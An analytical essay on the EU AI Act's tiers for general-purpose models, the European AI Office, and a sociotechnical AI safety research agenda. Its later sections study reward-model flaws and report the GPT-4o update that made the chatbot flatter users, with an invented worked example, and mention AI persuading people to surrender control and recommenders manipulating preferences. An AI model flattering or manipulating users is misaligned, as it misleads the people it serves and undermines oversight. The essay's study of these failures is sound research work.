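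The argument assumes that computation indicates generality and that generality indicates risk. The first link weakens over time because better training methods mean developers can get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The Future Society partly anticipated this by calling for updates.

Google (2023) opposed the stand-in altogether, arguing in an October paper that any additional tier should depend on a model's performance in evaluations, not on computation, training data or number of users. It has a point, since performance is closer to what regulators care about. But Google also wanted to leave the choice of evaluations to voluntary codes or similar forums. Because that choice would determine which models the rules covered, companies would have had a good deal of influence over who had to comply.

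*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, calls the Act's category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The harm from a model does depend on what people do with it, but the companies that build products on a model often can't see or fix its flaws, so some duties have to fall on the model's developer.

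The EU reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), The Future Society urged governments and the European Parliament to approve it as a difficult but successful compromise. The adopted Act partly resembles the organisation's proposals.

| | The Future Society's proposals | The Act as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers of models | Type I and Type II | General-purpose models, and those with "systemic risk" |
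| Test for the top tier | Generality, with training computation as a stand-in | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations in training; the Commission can also designate models |
| Duties in the lower tier | A subset of the full list | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Extra duties in the top tier | The rest of the list | Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
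| Open-source models | The same baseline scrutiny as others | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Power to intervene | Halting or changing development | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model on the market |

The similarity in the first two rows is not evidence that The Future Society caused the outcome. Google's paper described a tiered approach as a way to reconcile the positions of the Council and the Parliament, so the idea was already part of the negotiations, and many organisations were lobbying on it. In the last two rows, the law stops short of what Moës and his co-authors wanted. A power over models on the market comes late if the danger arises while a company is still training or testing one internally.

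### The European AI Office

The ten principles mention a European AI Office as a body that should have the power to update rules. The Act gives this power to the European Commission, including the power to update the computation threshold. The Future Society published a blueprint for the Office in 2023. The Commission set up the Office before the Act had formally passed so that preparations could start as soon as possible.

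The Office has limited independence. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* places it within the European Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office launched in May 2024 with five units, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. One dealt with consistent regulation, another with safety and systemic risks, and the other three supported research, beneficial uses and innovation. The Office therefore both promotes and regulates European AI, which is somewhat at odds with the principle that regulators should resist industry's influence.

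Staffing has also been a problem. At launch, the Commission expected the AI Office to employ more than 140 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million that the British institute started with. The British institute could also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two of the Office's staff had left to join it.

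By 2026, the Office had reached its staffing target. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that it had more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. If there were still about ten cutting-edge providers, as The Future Society counted in 2023, the unit had roughly four staff per provider. That seems enough to read safety reports, but may be too few to test every major new model in depth.

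The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from providers, and impose sanctions. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the network of safety institutes launched, no other member had comparable powers over general-purpose models. The Office can also bring in independent experts to evaluate models for it. This may be the quickest way to make up for its shortage of staff, provided the experts don't depend on the companies they are testing.

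## The research agenda on AI safety and society

Outside experts can help the AI Office only if they know what to test and how. Curtis and his co-authors worked on that problem in the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which existed in draft by April 2024. All fourteen signed the whole text, which doesn't identify who wrote each proposal.

The agenda starts from a disagreement between two groups of researchers. People in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that already exist, such as biased risk scores in criminal courts. People in "AI safety" have worried more about systems that exceed human abilities and escape human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe each side's main complaint in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Ethics researchers argue that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI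 is already hurting. Safety researchers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

Curtis and colleagues don't try to settle this, but they claim that both groups want AI to benefit society and that some research would serve both. The first claim is nearly empty, since hardly anyone wants AI to go badly. The second is more interesting, and the agenda has a good example. A very persuasive model could spread misinformation, which worries ethics researchers, and could also persuade people to give up control of it, which worries safety researchers. Both groups therefore need a reliable way to test how persuasive a model is.

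A sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, organisations and incentives around it, is supposed to join the two. The agenda's example is recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show. A system rewarded for each click can earn more by finding better videos, but also by gradually shifting the user's tastes towards whatever is easiest to predict. In the second case, the software works as designed and the user chooses freely, so inspecting either one alone would reveal no fault, because the harm comes from the feedback loop between them. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) defines the approach more broadly, to include the study of bureaucracy, labour, social conventions and power.

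### The proposals

The agenda has fifteen proposals, seven of them on governance. It rarely explains how to tell whether a proposal has worked, so most of the tests in the last column of this table are inferences from the stated aims.

| Problem | Research | Product | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely used models affect people who want different things | Compare formal ways of combining preferences | Rules precise enough to write into code | People who lose out still accept the procedure |
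| Responsibility for harm is unclear | Study how current law applies; develop audit logs and watermarks | Clearer duties and standards of proof | Courts can trace a harm to whoever caused it |
| Public deliberation may be for show | Run experiments on different formats | Evidence on which formats work | A developer or government changes a decision |
| AI systems affect people across borders | Design and pilot transnational democratic bodies | Something like a constitution for AI decisions | Developers obey a ruling they dislike |
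| Developers don't resemble the people they affect | Compare ways of consulting those people | Required feedback before release | Consultation finds harms that internal tests missed |
| Staff may see dangers that break no law | Study what potential whistleblowers need | Legal protection, a defence fund, security advice | Warnings come earlier, with less retaliation |
| Nobody can fully check a large model's workings | Separate the specification, the solution and the proof | Systems whose parts people can review | The proofs hold up in real use |

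The authors warn of "democracy washing" in public deliberation and want participants to have real power over decisions, which the public consultation before the Paris summit did not give them. The last and most technical proposal is for three AI tools. One would help people write down what they want, another would propose solutions, and the third would prove that a solution meets the written criteria. People could then argue about the criteria openly before the system acts. But a proof covers only what someone thought to specify, so this approach shifts much of the difficulty to writing the criteria.

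Five proposals concern understanding AI systems. Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model behaves as it does. Developers could use this research to find out whether a model relies on a person's race or on false information, and then remove that influence or withhold the model. Users need something simpler, such as cited sources or an honest estimate of uncertainty. The danger is that an explanation can sound right without matching what the model did.

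Curtis and colleagues set out tests for explanations of a model's behaviour, and most of the tests involve people. They ask whether users who have seen the explanation can predict what the model will do when the input changes, whether a person and the AI together outperform either alone, and whether the model responds as expected when someone corrects it. If users predict 60% of a model's answers correctly with or without the explanation, they have learned nothing useful from it about the model's behaviour, however plausible it sounds. Curtis and colleagues add that results will vary with users' knowledge and culture, so a test on engineers may reveal little about patients or teachers.

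Another proposal would bring accident investigation to AI. Investigators of the 1986 Challenger disaster looked at more than broken parts, and the authors want similar analysis of AI failures, with templates for the AI Incident Database and guidance in NIST's risk framework. Developers would have to install monitoring before a failure, because the evidence is hard to recover afterward. The obvious measure of success is whether the same kind of failure stops recurring. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly draws lessons from past disasters and recommends senior safety posts, self-criticism after near misses and rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for faults.

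These methods have limits. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report a discussion at Stanford of one hazard analysis method from safety engineering. The method assumes that analysts already know which losses they care about and have some control over the system. These assumptions fit a medical device better than a chatbot, which people can ask almost anything.

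The agenda also proposes shared evaluations of dangerous capabilities and social harms, with outside audits and rules on how the results affect a model's release. A fair test of those rules is whether a bad result ever delays a release. For the public, it proposes interactive teaching tools, which should help people better judge when to rely on AI.

The last three proposals deal with effects on society. One is to survey users regularly about good and bad experiences, because companies' own figures mostly count posts that break their rules. A survey by the University of Southern California's Neely Center found that 18% of Americans had used large language models by autumn 2023, few of them for companionship or mental health. Another is to build AI facilitators that make political discussions less hostile. Researchers could test these against human facilitators. The third is to define manipulation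 well enough to measure it, so that developers can check whether a system changes people's preferences to make its own task easier.

### Reward models and the GPT-4o update

The remaining proposal, on reward models, is the easiest to try out on a real system. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They use these to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Curtis and colleagues were concerned that developers rarely disclose or rigorously test these reward models, which leaves it unclear whose values the scores reflect. They proposed three lines of research:

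- testing a reward model on what it is for, such as honesty, and not only on whether it agrees with leftover data from its own training;
- looking for harmful biases and for tricks that raise the score without improving the answer;
- deciding which preferences a reward model should take into account at all.

OpenAI provided a test case seven weeks after the agenda went online, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

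Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. In the standard theory of RLHF, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set it out, training changes the probability of an answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model would give a candid answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 30% of the time. Candour scores one point higher on the primary signal, while flattery scores two points higher on the thumbs signal. With β = 2 and a 20% weight on thumbs, flattery falls to about 16% of answers. With a 50% weight, it rises to about 54%. The combined score starts to favour flattery once the weight on thumbs passes one third. These figures are invented, but they show that a signal can be harmless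 at a low weight and dominate at a higher one.

A tester following the agenda would write several hundred pairs of answers that differ mainly in flattery, then score them with each signal separately and with the planned mixture. The tester would also check whether adding a compliment to a bad answer raises its score. These tests would take much less time than training the chatbot and could have exposed the problem before anyone used it.

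OpenAI's checks were poorly suited to finding the model's sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after trials with a small share of users went well. Those trials measured users' immediate approval, which was close to what the new signal rewarded, so they were unlikely to show that approval was the wrong target.

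The third line of research concerns what the right target would be. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company also admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. The Neely Center had found little such use in 2023. Regular surveys like those in the agenda might have detected the change, which made flattery considerably more dangerous.

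A test of a reward model is only useful if it predicts how the finished chatbot behaves, and the record on this is mixed. RewardBench, the first widely used test, came from a team led by agenda co-author Nathan Lambert. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a harder benchmark but a similar problem. In one group of nine reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, while the chatbots trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better chatbot than the highest-scoring one. A tester who finds flattery in a reward model's scores should therefore confirm it by training a small model.

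Other researchers have since made progress on the question of values, though there is no evidence that the agenda prompted them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 entries. Models with similar training gave quite different rankings, and mentions of some groups, including Black and Jewish people, received unduly low scores. The team suspected that the low scores were a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text.

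In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the language models on which the reward models were built. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest and the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest. The team then trained its own reward models and found the difference surprisingly durable. This answers part of the agenda's question about how a model's early training and later fine-tuning interact. It also means that a reward model can reflect more than the human preferences it was trained on, even if those were carefully collected.

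Researchers have also started work on remedies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favour answers partly because of their position or their resemblance to a particular model's style. It significantly reduced some simple biases by adjusting the reward models' internal signals. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a trained explainer to find likely biases, then builds data to correct them. Most of this research needs access to the reward model, so outsiders can't repeat it on the largest companies' private ones.

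### How much common ground there is

Reward models are also good evidence for the agenda's claim that the two fields overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers from both fields and found shared work on human values, evaluation and governance. About 25% of the 59 papers that seriously tried to join the fields dealt with reward models, compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the agenda as one of several calls for a more sociotechnical approach to safety.

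But the share was even higher, at 37.5%, among the 32 papers that attacked the other field. Some of those papers disputed whether developers can combine contested values into a single target, which is an objection to the agenda's proposal on combining preferences. The two groups share this subject, but they may not have the same aims.

Cooperation between the two fields is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers, and 95.4% were classed as disengaged from the other field. This figure overstates the hostility, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss the dispute. The classification is also somewhat uncertain, since the researchers' own first ratings agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they had read its reasons. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations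 stayed within one field. Both datasets end in 2025, so neither study could show much effect from an agenda posted in March of that year.

A better argument for overlap comes from a mathematical result that Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented at the Stanford workshop, as Valenzuela and Harding describe it. Suppose that someone cares about several independent things, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises for long enough will sacrifice the missing ones until the outcome is arbitrarily bad. Safety researchers use this to explain why a badly specified goal is dangerous. If each of those things matters to a different group of people, the same result implies that a group left out of the objective ends up worse off than before. The result depends on the things being independent, which they often aren't, but it gives safety researchers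 a reason of their own to care about inclusion.

The criticism from the ethics side extends beyond inclusion. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. They pointed out that companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Curtis and his co-authors largely accept this argument. They cite the editorial, and Seth Lazar commented on a draft of their research agenda.

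They are less convincing on power. The proposals on liability and whistleblowers would constrain companies, but the authors left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions and changing corporate structures. That rule is reasonable for a research agenda, but it excludes the measures that someone worried about concentrated power would probably want first. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* makes a related objection to politicians who unite both groups behind "safe AI", arguing that this may produce more standards and reporting requirements while surveillance and the decline of workers' power continue. The agenda's authors acknowledge that they needed more expertise in social justice, law and international governance.

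The agenda also doesn't rank its fifteen proposals, estimate their costs or specify who should carry them out. The authors selected proposals partly by convenience, dropping ideas that nobody was available to discuss in depth. A broad list can still be useful to both a lawyer and an interpretability researcher, since they aren't competing for the same work, but it is much less help to a funder who can afford two projects. The reward model proposal would be a sensible first choice because it identifies something specific to test and the tests can fail. The proposal for transnational democracy may matter more if it works, but the agenda gives no way to tell whether a pilot is succeeding.
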